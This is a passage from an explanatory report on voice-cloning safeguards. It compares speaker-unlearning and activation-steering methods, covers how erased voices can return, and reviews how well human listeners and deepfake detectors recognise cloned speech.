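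TGU scored 0.871 for the forget speakers, the highest of any method. But the original model scored 0.846 while imitating those speakers faithfully, so the metric barely distinguishes a model that has forgotten a voice from one that still imitates it. The metric also compares voices only in pairs and does not measure how much the altered model's output varies. A model that always used the same average-sounding voice could therefore score as high as one that used random voices, or even higher.

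A plot of the embeddings for eight forget speakers is more convincing. It shows the output that TGU generated from different speakers' clips mixed together, with no visible grouping by speaker. The replacement voice would therefore give someone little help in identifying the original speaker.

### A speaker absent from the training data

Most people who ask a developer not to clone their voice will not have been in the model's training data. Kim and colleagues tested this case by applying their methods to the VoiceBox model with a speaker from a separate collection. The generated speech's similarity to that person's voice fell from 0.678 to 0.186 with TGU and to 0.157 with SGU. TGU again did less harm to the copying of speakers the model was meant to keep, with a similarity of 0.630 compared with 0.602 under SGU. The person's absence from the original training data made little difference,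 as one would expect if the methods teach the model a new response to a voice rather than remove stored information about it.

The side effects may depend on the model's original training. Kim and colleagues repeated the ten-speaker experiment on a VoiceBox they had trained on a different collection, LibriTTS. TGU reduced similarity to the forget speakers from 0.503 to 0.184, but this time similarity to the retain speakers fell by about a tenth, from 0.610 to 0.548. The unlearning ran for 10,000 training steps instead of 145,000, which may have left too little time for the retain speakers' scores to recover.

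### Steering the model while it runs

Retraining a model for each new request is slow. In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) propose TruS, which changes the model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) instead of its weights. They tested it on F5-TTS, which also turns noise into speech in small steps, passing the data through a stack of processing blocks at each step.

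TruS relies on the idea that a speaker's identity corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on one clip from each of 30 retain speakers and average their activations, separately for each block and step. Call this average P. It represents a voice in general.
2. Run the model on the clip of the person who has opted out. Call the activations X.
3. Subtract P from X and scale the result to length 1. This gives S = (X − P) / ‖X − P‖, the direction in which this person differs from the average.
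4. Find the blocks where X is least like P, and the steps within them where the difference is greatest.
5. At those points, replace X with X′ = X − α(X · S)S, where α sets the strength of the change.

X · S measures how far the activations extend in the person's direction, and the formula subtracts that part. In an invented example with only two numbers, let X = (3, 4) and P = (0, 4). The difference X − P is (3, 0), so S = (1, 0) and X · S = 3. With α = 1, the new activations are (0, 4), which removes the part that distinguishes the person. Lee and colleagues use α = 1.2, which overshoots and gives (−0.6, 4). The second number, which in this example might carry the words or the emotion, stays the same.

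TruS reduced speaker similarity from 0.657 to 0.477 for ten speakers in the F5-TTS training data, and from 0.668 to 0.488 for ten speakers outside it. The word error rate barely changed for the first group but rose from 2.03% to 3.26% for the second. In a separate test on acted emotional speech, the score for matching the clip's emotion stayed almost the same, at 0.723 compared with 0.732.

These reductions are partial. When Lee and colleagues applied SGU to F5-TTS, similarity fell to 0.106, so TruS reduced similarity for trained speakers by only about a third as much. The score also depends on the settings, and similarity to the trained speakers was 0.525 when the average included 50 retain speakers instead of 30. Lee and colleagues used only automatic measures, and listeners might still recognise a person at a similarity of 0.48.

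The operator of TruS keeps a pool of embeddings of people who have opted out and applies the steering only to their clips. Everyone else gets the original model's output unchanged, which is why Lee and colleagues report no loss for those speakers. This assumes that the system always identifies the speaker correctly, but in practice it would make the same errors as a blocked-voice list.

A hosted service that has recognised a forbidden voice can refuse the clip, which protects the person better than a weakened imitation. Steering makes more sense where the service must return some speech, for example in a live translation that would otherwise fall silent. It offers little protection in an open-weight model, because a user can run the unchanged weights without it.

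### Why two papers disagree about the same method

Lee and colleagues also tested TGU on F5-TTS, where it performed much worse than its inventors, Kim and colleagues, had reported on VoiceBox. Similarity to the forget speakers was 0.510, compared with 0.169 on VoiceBox. Similarity to the retain speakers fell from 0.678 to 0.549, a far greater loss than on VoiceBox. SGU suppressed the forget speakers thoroughly but also reduced similarity to the retain speakers to 0.290, so the model had lost much of its ability to clone anyone.

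TGU removed about three-quarters of the original similarity on VoiceBox but less than a quarter on F5-TTS. The papers may have used different embedding models, but that cannot explain the gap, because each reduction is measured against the same paper's score for its unaltered model.

Differences between the two models are a more likely cause. VoiceBox receives text that specifies which sound belongs at each moment, so the teacher's replacement speech lines up exactly with the forget speaker's recording. F5-TTS infers the timing, which may make the teacher's speech a poorer target. The training data also differ, since Kim and colleagues used audiobooks and F5-TTS was trained on Emilia, a large multilingual collection.

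Tuning may also have played a part. Lee and colleagues adapted code that Kim and colleagues had released, and settings that suit VoiceBox may not suit F5-TTS. Researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method than a competitor's, and in each paper the new method looks best overall. An independent team could settle this by tuning TGU and TruS equally carefully on both models, with the same speakers and embedding model. Until then, developers using other models can't assume that TGU will match the 0.169 it achieved on VoiceBox.

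The papers also disagree about whether SGU and TGU can handle people outside the training data. Lee and colleagues write that the two methods "cannot handle unseen individuals" and describe TruS as the first method that can. Kim and colleagues' test on a speaker absent from training contradicts this, although it involved only one person. For their own unseen speakers, Lee and colleagues compared TruS only with the unaltered F5-TTS, not with SGU or TGU.

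The objection about computing time is stronger. TGU took 430 hours, or about 18 days, on two professional graphics cards to make F5-TTS refuse ten people's voices. SGU took 48 hours. TruS needs only one clip of each new person and no training, so a service could act on a request the same day. Whether retraining can keep up with a stream of requests is a separate question.

If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, whether the protection stays with the model matters more than speed. A consent check, a blocked-voice list and TruS work only if whoever runs the model keeps them switched on. Speaker unlearning changes the weights, so every downloaded copy includes the protection, but only for people whose requests the developer handled before release. Anyone who asks later can be protected in the next version, but copies already downloaded can still imitate them.

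## Does voice erasure survive many requests, similar voices and attempts to undo it?

Speaker unlearning worked well on VoiceBox when the developer erased ten people's voices together. A real service would receive many more requests, one after another, and some would come from people who sound alike. In one 2026 study, erasure grew weaker as the list of voices to erase grew. In another from the same year, erasing a second voice brought back the first, until the researchers found a way to prevent it.

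### From one voice to a hundred

Lertpetchpun and colleagues at the University of Southern California (USC) tried to erase 1, 15 and then 100 voices from StyleTTS2, which converts a reference clip into an embedding of the speaker's style. They retrained the model to give the speakers being erased a different style. Some versions also penalized the model for coming close to any of those speakers' real voices.

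They scored each clone by its similarity to its own reference clip, then used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well the scores separated retain speakers from forget speakers. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen clone of a retain speaker scores higher than a randomly chosen clone of a forget speaker. For example, if three retain clones score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70 and two forget clones score 0.80 and 0.50, the retain clone scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUC of 1 means complete separation, and 0.5 means none.

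The table shows the retrained model with the highest AUC for each length of list. The unaltered model scored about 0.5 every time.

| Forget speakers | AUC | Similarity, retain speakers | Similarity, forget speakers | WER, forget speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 7.9% |
| 15 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 2.9% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 5.3% |

With 100 people on the list, a forget speaker's clone was closer to the real voice than a retain speaker's clone in about 36% of pairs. Much of this decline came from damage to other people's voices. The forget speakers' clones had an average similarity score of 0.72, only slightly above the 0.68 that this embedding model typically gives to different people. But the score for retain speakers' clones dropped from 0.87 to 0.78, almost halfway to the score for different people. Erasing a single speaker gave an excellent result, but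 it nearly tripled the word error rate for that person.

Lertpetchpun and colleagues attribute the problem to crowding. Each voice occupies a region in the model's space of styles, and the regions of the speakers to be forgotten overlap more as the list grows. Training that moves the output away from one listed voice can then move it towards another. The researchers suspect that pushing the output strongly away from the listed voices also takes it outside the range of natural voices, which would explain the extra word errors.

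Because an average can hide a bad failure, the researchers also compared the output with every forget speaker and took the highest similarity. With the best method for 100 speakers, it was 0.91, above the 0.86 at which their software classifies two recordings as the same person. This worst-case figure is hard to interpret because, on a long list, one person's substitute voice will sometimes resemble somebody else. Even an ideal filter, which always identified the speaker correctly and gave each forget speaker a substitute voice, had a worst case of 0.94.

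Kim and colleagues saw no such decline on VoiceBox, but they tested shorter lists. With teacher-guided unlearning, similarity to the forget speakers was 0.164 when the list had one person, 0.159 with three and 0.169 with ten, while similarity to the retain speakers stayed at about 0.63. Repeating that test with 100 people would show whether the decline comes from StyleTTS2 or from the length of the list.

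In the USC study, speakers outside the training data were easier to suppress, with an AUC of 0.99 for one person and 0.81 for 15. That is some good news for ordinary people, whose recordings are unlikely to be in that data. Software produced all these scores, and no listeners checked them.

### Erasing one voice can bring back another

Requests for erasure would arrive over months and years. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) simulated this on VoiceBox in *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*. They erased one voice at a time, without access to recordings of the voices they had already erased. Three of the four researchers had helped invent teacher-guided unlearning, so they had little reason to make it look bad.

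Their older method cut the output's similarity to the first speaker from 0.721 to 0.164. When they then erased a second person, the similarity to the first speaker rose to 0.612. They count anything above 0.32 as a failure to forget, because that is about the top of the normal range for recordings of two different people. By this standard, the method no longer protected the first speaker after the second erasure.

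| Method | First speaker, after request 1 | After request 2 | After request 3 | Retain speakers, after request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.164 | 0.612 | 0.603 | 0.582 |
| Sample-guided unlearning | 0.165 | 0.178 | 0.233 | 0.315 |
| CORTIS | 0.162 | 0.185 | 0.172 | 0.557 |

The model re-learns the first voice because, while it is being trained to stop imitating the second, it also trains on retain speakers, whose voices it should still be able to imitate. That training strengthens its general ability to imitate any voice from a clip, with no exception for the first speaker, so the weights that had blocked the first voice can change back. Sample-guided unlearning avoided most of this re-learning, but only by ruining the model's imitation of other people.

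Kim, Kang and colleagues' solution, CORTIS (Cumulative ORThogonal Identity Suppression), limits which weights each new erasure can change and in which direction.

**Masking** selects the weights. For each weight, the software estimates the Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the training error is to changes in that weight. It then calculates a score:

score = F(new speaker) / max(F(retain speakers), F(each earlier forget speaker))

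Suppose one weight has a value of 8 for the new speaker and at most 2 for anyone else, so its score is 4. Another weight also has a value of 8 for the new speaker but 16 for someone the developer has already erased, so its score is 0.5. Only the 30% of weights with the highest scores can change, which tends to exclude weights that earlier erasures relied on.

**Orthogonal projection** controls the direction. During each erasure, the software records samples of how training pushes the weights and condenses them into a few main directions, U. In later erasures it removes the part of each update δ that lies along those directions:

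δ′ = δ − U(Uᵀδ)

Suppose a model has two weights, the one protected direction is U = (0.6, 0.8), and the update is δ = (2, 1). The update's component along U is 2×0.6 + 1×0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the update leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to U and so does not reverse the earlier change.

Masking alone was not enough. After the third request, similarity to the first two speakers had risen to 0.334 and 0.397 without projection, compared with 0.172 and 0.148 with it.

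After five erasure requests, CORTIS kept similarity to all five erased voices between 0.033 and 0.178. But similarity to the speakers the model should still be able to imitate had fallen from 0.649 to 0.527, and Kim, Kang and colleagues count anything below 0.46 as a failure to imitate them. The losses varied from request to request, so any forecast is crude. Similarity would fall below 0.46 at the eighth request if it kept dropping at the average rate over all five requests, or at about the thirteenth at the slower rate of the last three.

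Very long sequences of requests are also a problem because CORTIS stores a fixed number of protected directions, which keeps the resources needed for each step constant. Thousands of people would have to share these directions, so some earlier protection would probably weaken. If the number grew instead, each new erasure could change the model in fewer ways. The experiment also did not test the hardest cases, in which voices are very similar, as no two of its five voices had a similarity above 0.233.

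### Keeping a record of whom to forget

A developer could prevent re-learning by training on every earlier requester's recordings whenever a new request arrived, but it would then have to keep the recordings of people who may have asked it to delete them. Kim, Kang and colleagues call this the data retention paradox. Repeating the work is also slow. Teacher-guided unlearning took 29 hours for one request, and by the third request, redoing it for the whole list took 87.5 hours.

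A developer using CORTIS doesn't need to keep recordings of the people it has erased, but it must still store Fisher values and protected directions derived from those recordings. The CORTIS researchers object to a rival method partly because it stores a separate altered model for each person, which reveals the changes specific to that voice. A regulator could reasonably ask whether CORTIS's stored directions do the same. The question applies more directly to blocked-voice lists and the steering method of Lee and colleagues, which need an embedding of every person they protect.

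The law may let a company keep a person's voiceprint solely to protect them, if they consent and can withdraw that consent later. This would be more honest than promising to delete everything while keeping whatever lets the system refuse to clone the voice.

Deleting the recordings also causes a problem when the developer trains a new model, because the stored directions describe changes to the old model's weights and would not carry over. The developer would have to ask everyone for recordings again or leave those people unprotected.

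### How long lists cost time and accuracy

CORTIS took 3.5 hours per request on two Nvidia A100 data-centre graphics cards. Each erasure starts from the result of the last, so the developer cannot run them in parallel. For one model, 1,000 requests would take 3,500 hours, or about 146 days. Alibaba had a newer Qwen speech model about six months after Qwen3-TTS, so a developer on that schedule would finish the list shortly before it had to start again on a new model. Faster hardware or erasing people in groups would help, but the CORTIS experiments handled only one person per request.

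A blocked-voice list can take on a new name at once, but better matching software only postpones the problem of wrong refusals. If the software wrongly matched an innocent clip once in 100,000 comparisons instead of once in 10,000, the chance of at least one wrong match would still reach 63% on a list of 100,000 people, again assuming independent comparisons:

1 − 0.99999^100,000 ≈ 63%

Software that is ten times as accurate therefore allows a list only ten times as long. In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent. People with common voices would probably match many entries, while others would match none. Fewer people would be refused than if errors were independent, but the same people would be refused repeatedly.

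A filter in the USC study performed badly even with one person on the list. It used the researchers' speaker-matching software at its usual threshold of 0.86 and substituted another voice when it found a match. Retain speakers' similarity to their own clips fell from 0.87 to 0.63, the same score that forget speakers received when the ideal filter replaced their voices. The ordinary filter must therefore have replaced most of the retain speakers' voices too. The ideal filter left retain speakers at 0.87, so the problem was in recognising the speaker.

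### People who naturally sound alike

Speaker unlearning has no visible similarity threshold, but the altered model still has to respond differently to similar voices. Kim and colleagues tested this on retain speakers who had at least one recording with a similarity above 0.40 to a forget speaker's. Clones of these speakers scored 0.637 with the original model, 0.622 after teacher-guided unlearning and 0.411 after sample-guided unlearning. Across all retain speakers, the teacher-guided model's clones were no worse for those who sounded more like a forget speaker.

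This is encouraging, but a similarity of 0.40 is not especially close. Recordings of the same person usually score at least 0.46 with this type of embedding, so the test may have included few people whose voices a listener would confuse. It also involved only ten forget speakers. With a longer list, many more people would sound similar to someone on it.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that protecting one person could deny useful technology to others with similar voices. For example, a woman about to lose her speech to illness might sound like a well-known singer who has opted out. A service that refused to preserve the woman's voice would give the singer control over someone else's voice, but a service that accepted anyone who claimed to sound like the singer naturally would give impostors an easy excuse.

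On a hosted service, a live consent check would let the woman clone her own voice despite the match. Courts can deal with anyone who uses a natural resemblance to deceive customers, as they do with human imitators. The service should not make the final decision, because it has an interest in avoiding complaints from famous people. It could publish its error rates and let people appeal a refusal to an independent reviewer.

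None of this works for a voice erased from the weights of a downloaded model. The model cannot check consent, and a person whose voice it wrongly refuses to clone has nobody to appeal to. The developer would have to look for such errors before release by testing the model on volunteers who sound like the people whose voices were erased, including their close relatives.

### Can someone restore an erased voice?

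Neither the USC study nor the CORTIS paper tests whether someone can deliberately recover an erased voice, and both leave this to future work. The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment by Kim and colleagues, who retrained a model on recordings of ten people whose voices had been erased from it through teacher-guided unlearning.

| Model | Similarity, forget speakers | Similarity, retain speakers |
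|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 |
| After unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 |
| Retrained with 15 minutes per person | 0.735 | 0.303 |
| Retrained with 1 minute per person | 0.162 | 0.226 |

With 15 minutes of speech per person, the erased voices came back completely, although the model became much worse at imitating anyone else. Kim and colleagues argue that this is not true recovery, because the model becomes specialised in a few voices, and anyone with that much audio could train another text-to-speech model instead. But this distinction matters little to the person being imitated, and voice actors, celebrities and politicians usually have far more than 15 minutes of speech in public.

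The one-minute result is more reassuring for people with few recordings online. Kim and colleagues conclude that a phone scammer with a short sample could not feasibly restore the voice. But they tried only one form of retraining on one model, so other attempts might still succeed. The re-learning that Kim, Kang and colleagues later found is a reason for caution, because it brought the first speaker's similarity back to 0.612 without any of that person's recordings and without anyone trying to restore the voice.

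**Indirect evidence from other models.** Researchers have studied recovery more thoroughly in image classifiers, image generators and language models than in voice models. Their results can't be used to estimate a recovery rate for voices, but they show how much erasure methods can differ.

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) tested unlearning on software that classifies images. After unlearning, the software's accuracy on the examples it was meant to forget was about 50%. Further training on only the other examples raised this to nearly 100%. A model trained from scratch without the forgotten examples stayed at 50%, which suggests that unlearning had hidden the information rather than removed it.

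Harmless changes can also weaken erasure in image generators. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased the concept of a gun, then used four pictures to adapt the models to draw a particular dog. With one common erasure method, prompts for a gun succeeded 2% of the time before this adaptation and 24% after it. With the researchers' own method, which avoids changing the parts of the model that later training tends to preserve, the rate rose from zero to 6%. They warn that no method of this kind guarantees protection against someone who deliberately retrains the model on the erased concept.

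Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used a projection related to CORTIS's to strengthen erasure against later training. It stopped Van Gogh's style from returning in a model where it had previously come back. It only delayed the return of golf balls in one model and made no difference in another. In four of the eight combinations of method and concept they tested, the erasure held without any extra defence.

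Attempts to undo erasure by retraining have had equally mixed results. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tests whether retraining can restore Van Gogh's style after six different erasure methods. One method's success at suppressing the style fell from 99% to zero after brief retraining, while another's fell only from 92% to 72.5%. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports that erased material rebounded sharply in language models after some methods, while the best kept the model close to one that had never seen the material. Erasure was harder still to reverse in a model that answers questions about images. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), retraining on a fifth of the forgotten data raised that model's accuracy on the material only from 29.3% to 30.6%.

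Voices may be harder to keep erased than facts or painting styles. A language model must relearn an erased fact from some source, but a voice-cloning model is given the erased voice in the reference clip. It only has to start copying the voice in such clips again, and training on other speakers reinforces that copying. Developers should therefore test whether an erased voice returns after ordinary further training and after deliberate attempts to restore it, and have human listeners check the results.

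### Copies of the original model

Even an irreversible erasure would not affect copies of the original model that people have already downloaded. Someone with an unaltered copy of Qwen3-TTS could still clone the person's voice, whatever protection Alibaba might add to a later version. They could also use a model from another developer that never received the person's erasure request.

Developers have little control over an openly released speech model once people have copied it. In September 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had disabled the online repository for its open model VibeVoice after finding that people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. Users had already copied the code and weights, and they put both back online. Releasing a new version with certain voices erased would also have left those copies unchanged.

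A developer has more choices before a model's first release. Microsoft later published a real-time version of VibeVoice with ready-made voices in encoded form, and it asks anyone who wants a custom voice to contact it. This design restricts cloning for everyone instead of relying on a list of people to protect. It also makes the model less useful to people with a good reason to clone a voice, and anyone can use an unrestricted model instead while such models remain available.

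## How well do detectors and listeners recognise cloned speech?

Nobody can recall the cloning models that people have already downloaded, so cloned speech will keep reaching listeners. What they need to know about it varies. A relative who answers a call for money needs to know whether the voice is synthetic. A voice actor suing over a synthetic voice has to show whose voice it resembles. An investigator wants to know which system made the speech, as a step towards finding whoever used it. Each question needs its own tool:

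- **Is it synthetic?** A deepfake detector looks for differences between recorded and generated speech.
- **Whose voice does it resemble?** Speaker verification compares the clip's speaker embedding with that of a known person.
- **Which system made it?** Source tracing compares the clip with the output of known generators.

Speaker verification cannot replace a deepfake detector, because a good clone reproduces the voice features that verification checks. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes a verification system that accepted one real person as another in only 0.01% of attempts, but accepted a high proportion of the clones from each of the three cloning systems tested.

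### What people hear

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested listeners on clones of 220 people's voices, each made from two short recordings with ElevenLabs' instant cloning service.

One group of 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be artificial. The typical (median) listener answered "same person" for:

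- 100% of pairs in which both clips were real and came from one person
- 83% of pairs that matched a real clip with that person's clone
- 11% of pairs that matched two real people with similar voices

Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real clips and 61% of the clones, when guessing would have scored 50%. About a fifth of the listeners did no better than guessing on the clones.

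Someone who answers a scam call is more like the first group, because they are not expecting a clone. They may do worse than either group, since they are frightened and the caller is rushing them. But they know the real voice well, whereas the listeners in both groups were judging strangers' voices. A test using the voices of listeners' own relatives would show which effect is stronger.

Listeners judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. In a small follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. Barrington and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. This advice is easy to follow, but the evidence for it is tentative because the unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the follow-up was too small to separate the two effects. Many listeners relied on background noise, which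 did not help distinguish real voices from cloned ones.

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, tested listeners with an online game in which 1,768 players judged 35,532 clips, about half of them real and the rest generated by 138 systems. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, close to the 72.9% in a similar 2021 game, but only 64.1% of the real clips, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of genuine speech, and that this loss of trust may do more harm than deception.

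The choice of clips may partly explain the decline. The 2021 game used studio recordings, while the newer one included clips that volunteers recorded on their own equipment and celebrity clips from the internet. A poor recording of a real person can sound fake. Other studies found the opposite tendency. Barrington's listeners called clips real more often than fake, and *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports a consistent bias towards labelling clones as human. People who choose to play a game about spotting fakes are probably suspicious from the start.

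The game's steady average for fakes also combines different results for different generators. Players recognised 76.8% of fakes from the family of models that includes F5-TTS, 65.9% from models that predict audio codes, as VALL-E does, and 61.3% from commercial services. Many of the most widely available cloning tools belong to the two groups whose fakes players recognised less often.

Practice helps a little at best. In a game that revealed the answer after each round, players scored 67% in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15, but those who kept playing may have been better from the start. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices without making their answers more accurate.

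### How a detector reaches a verdict

Most modern detectors work in four steps:

1. The software divides the clip into frames of about 25 milliseconds.
2. A large speech model, such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, turns each frame into a list of several hundred numbers. The model has already learned from huge amounts of unlabelled speech, so the numbers capture fine details of the sound.
3. A smaller classifier, trained on examples of real and synthetic speech, combines the frames into a single score. Here a higher score means that the clip is more likely to be real.
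4. The software flags the clip as synthetic if the score falls below a threshold.

Developers usually add noise, echo and compression to the training clips so that the detector does not rely on details that these would destroy. They also often combine several detectors.

Raising the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real speech. Suppose five real clips score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.3, and five fakes score 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 wrongly flags one real clip and misses one fake, so both error rates are 20%. Raising it to 0.65 catches every fake but flags two real clips. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal, which is 20% in this example.

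The EER is convenient for comparing detectors, but it assumes an ideal threshold found by looking at the answers. A bank or platform has to choose its threshold in advance. In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) describe a detection challenge they organised. The entry with the lowest EER, 2.59%, accepted every fake as real at the threshold the organisers had set beforehand, because that threshold was about −0.64 and all the entry's scores lay between 0 and 1.

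Replacing each score y with ln(y / (1 − y)) greatly reduced the errors. This turns 0.9 into 2.20 and 0.2 into −1.39, which puts low scores below the threshold. Adjusting scores to suit a preset threshold is called calibration, which the organisers had encouraged but not required. A buyer who compared detectors by EER alone would not notice uncalibrated scores.

### Controlled tests

That challenge, ASVspoof 5, is the latest in a series that began in 2015. Its real speech comes from volunteers who recorded audiobooks on their own equipment. The final test had 138,688 real clips and 542,086 fakes made with 16 methods absent from the official training data.

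| Detector | EER on ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|
| Two older designs, supplied for comparison | 29% and 36% |
| Best team using only the official training data | 8.6% |
| Best team free to use pretrained speech models | 2.6% |
| Four commercial detectors in 2026 | 0.4% to 0.8% |

The first three rows come from the organisers' earlier report, *ASVspoof 5* (2024). The commercial scores come from the academic leaderboard *Speech DF Arena* (2026), as listed in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a report by a company that sells detectors. The test is now close to solved, although the last row is only a rough guide because the leaderboard does not document which part of the test it used.

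A detector's overall error rate can hide large differences between cloning methods, and newer methods are not always harder to detect. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) describes a detector with an overall equal error rate (EER) of 3.60%, but its EER for individual methods ranged from 0.48% to 7.74%. The hardest method to detect was based on YourTTS, a zero-shot system from 2022. For teams restricted to the official training data, the hardest was an even older method that joins fragments of recorded speech.

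Seven of the 16 methods altered the audio specifically to fool detectors or speaker verification. One of these alterations, called Malafide, substantially raised error rates for teams restricted to the official data. Teams that used pretrained models did much better, although the altered clips were generally still harder to detect than ordinary fakes. The attackers tuned their alterations against stand-in detectors rather than the teams' own, so someone who could repeatedly test clips against the real detector might fool it more often.

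### Why good scores do not carry over

Four of the top five teams allowed to use pretrained models let the organisers test their detectors on other collections. The detectors' equal error rates were 3.3% to 4.3% on a sample from ASVspoof 5 and 10.4% to 12.3% on the 2015 edition. On the 2019 edition they were 16.3% to 26.6%, even though its fakes were made with much older technology than ASVspoof 5's. The detectors had evidently learned features of the ASVspoof 5 collection itself as well as general signs of synthetic speech.

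Adding training data does not always make a detector more accurate. Wang, Delgado and colleagues trained a detector on different combinations of ASVspoof data and tested it on 14 collections. Training on the 2015 and ASVspoof 5 data gave an overall equal error rate (EER) of 12.65%, and adding the 2019 data raised it to 14.09%.

Detectors do even worse on recordings that have circulated in public. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) describes a benchmark of real and fake material from social media and from users of a detection platform, including 56.5 hours of audio. The AUC of open-source audio detectors was 48% lower on this benchmark than on earlier ones. A drop of that size would take a perfect detector from an AUC of 1 to 0.52, when guessing scores 0.5. Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), and human forensic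 analysts were more accurate than any of them.

Part of this gap comes from changes to a recording after it is made. Compression discards faint sounds that listeners will not miss, which can include the traces a detector needs. A traditional phone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 Hz, so it removes any evidence above that range. Background music and echo can mask the traces that remain. In ASVspoof 5, phone-quality compression caused more errors than compression that kept a wider range of frequencies.

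The worst results came from Encodec, a codec that uses a neural network to compress and rebuild sound. Many speech generators build their output in a similar way, so a genuine recording passed through such a codec can carry the same traces as a fake. If phone and meeting software adopts neural codecs or neural noise removal, detectors that rely on those traces will flag more genuine callers as fake.

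ASVspoof has always used English, and detectors trained on English can also do worse on languages missing from their training data. The same product may therefore be less help to a cloning victim who speaks a less-studied language.

Detectors may also miss cloned speech in clips that are only partly synthetic. If someone puts a few cloned words into a genuine speech, the real parts may outweigh them when a detector gives the whole clip a single score. Most of the tests described here use clips that are entirely real or entirely synthetic, so their error rates do not apply to a clip of a politician with one altered word.

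### Tests on current voices

Deepfake-Eval-2024 is now dated because it lacks several text-to-speech designs released in 2024 and 2025, as *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out. The newest tests include current generators, but their organisers made the fakes themselves instead of collecting them from the internet.

For *RADAR Challenge 2026*, Luong, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 102,726 clips in English, Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese, including Singapore English and Taiwanese Mandarin. The fake clips came from ten systems, including Qwen3-TTS, Chatterbox, CosyVoice 3.0 and ElevenLabs. They then applied random combinations of compression, noise, music, echo and phone-like filtering to real and fake clips.

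The best team had an equal error rate of 5.10%, and the next three had 5.67%, 8.04% and 9.05%. A well-known open detector trained on 2019 data had 42.6%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. The runner-up's error rate rose from 1.27% on the easier English practice clips to 5.67% on the real test.

An equal error rate (EER) of about 5% is a fair estimate of what a strong research team could achieve in 2026 on compressed, noisy speech in several languages. It is a less precise estimate for cloned voices, because about 43% of the fakes used the stock voices of commercial services and only the open-source systems cloned particular people. Luong and colleagues also acknowledge that simulated processing may differ from what real platforms do to a recording.

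Commercial detectors do much better on cleaner speech. Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* uses 4,524 English clips, half real and half from about 25 generators, and its answers are private. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) reproduce the full October 2026 ranking in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. They work for Neural Defend, whose two detectors came first with three errors each. The number of detectors with at least 95% accuracy rose from two in May to 13 in October.

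The choice of product still matters a lot. Hive's detector missed 30.5% of the fakes, while Reality Defender's wrongly flagged 53.7% of the real clips it accepted. Nine of the 11 detectors with downloadable weights scored between 48% and 63%, and one of them labelled every clip fake. An individual or small newsroom that relies on a free detector may therefore get results little better than chance.

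The top scores probably overstate how well these products would work on a phone call. The real clips come from three public collections that developers often use for training, so a detector could score higher by recognising which collection a clip came from. Most commercial vendors ran their own software and sent in the answers. Podonos has made two versions of the test that imitate phone networks, but it had published no results for either by the end of October. Those results would be the most useful evidence for families worried about scam calls.

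### Detectors built for one person

If a clip is supposedly of a particular person, a detector can compare it with genuine recordings of that person to check whether it departs from how they normally speak. This approach needs fewer examples of fake speech, so it depends less on the detector having been trained on output from the same generator.

Salvi, Negroni and colleagues (2025), in *Phoneme-Level Analysis for Person-of-Interest Speech Deepfake Detection*, describe one that works with phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words:

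1. Collect 100 genuine clips of the person, split them into phonemes, and turn each phoneme into a list of numbers. These lists form the person's profile.
2. Split the suspicious clip in the same way.
3. For each phoneme in the clip, find the most similar example of the same phoneme in the profile and record the distance between them, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity.
4. Average the distances. A high average suggests a fake.

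If three phonemes in a clip have distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 from the person's usual speech, the average is 0.3, and the clip differs most at the third phoneme. A detector that gives only one score for the whole clip cannot show where the difference is.

The phoneme method's accuracy was modest. Salvi and colleagues compared it with a simpler profile that describes each clip as a whole. On a collection of longer clips, the phoneme method had an equal error rate (EER) of 17.6%, against 26.5% for the simpler one. On ASVspoof 2019, where it often had less than a second of usable speech, its EER was 25.8%, against 6.8% for the simpler one. Heavy noise raised the phoneme method's EER by an average of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for the simpler method.

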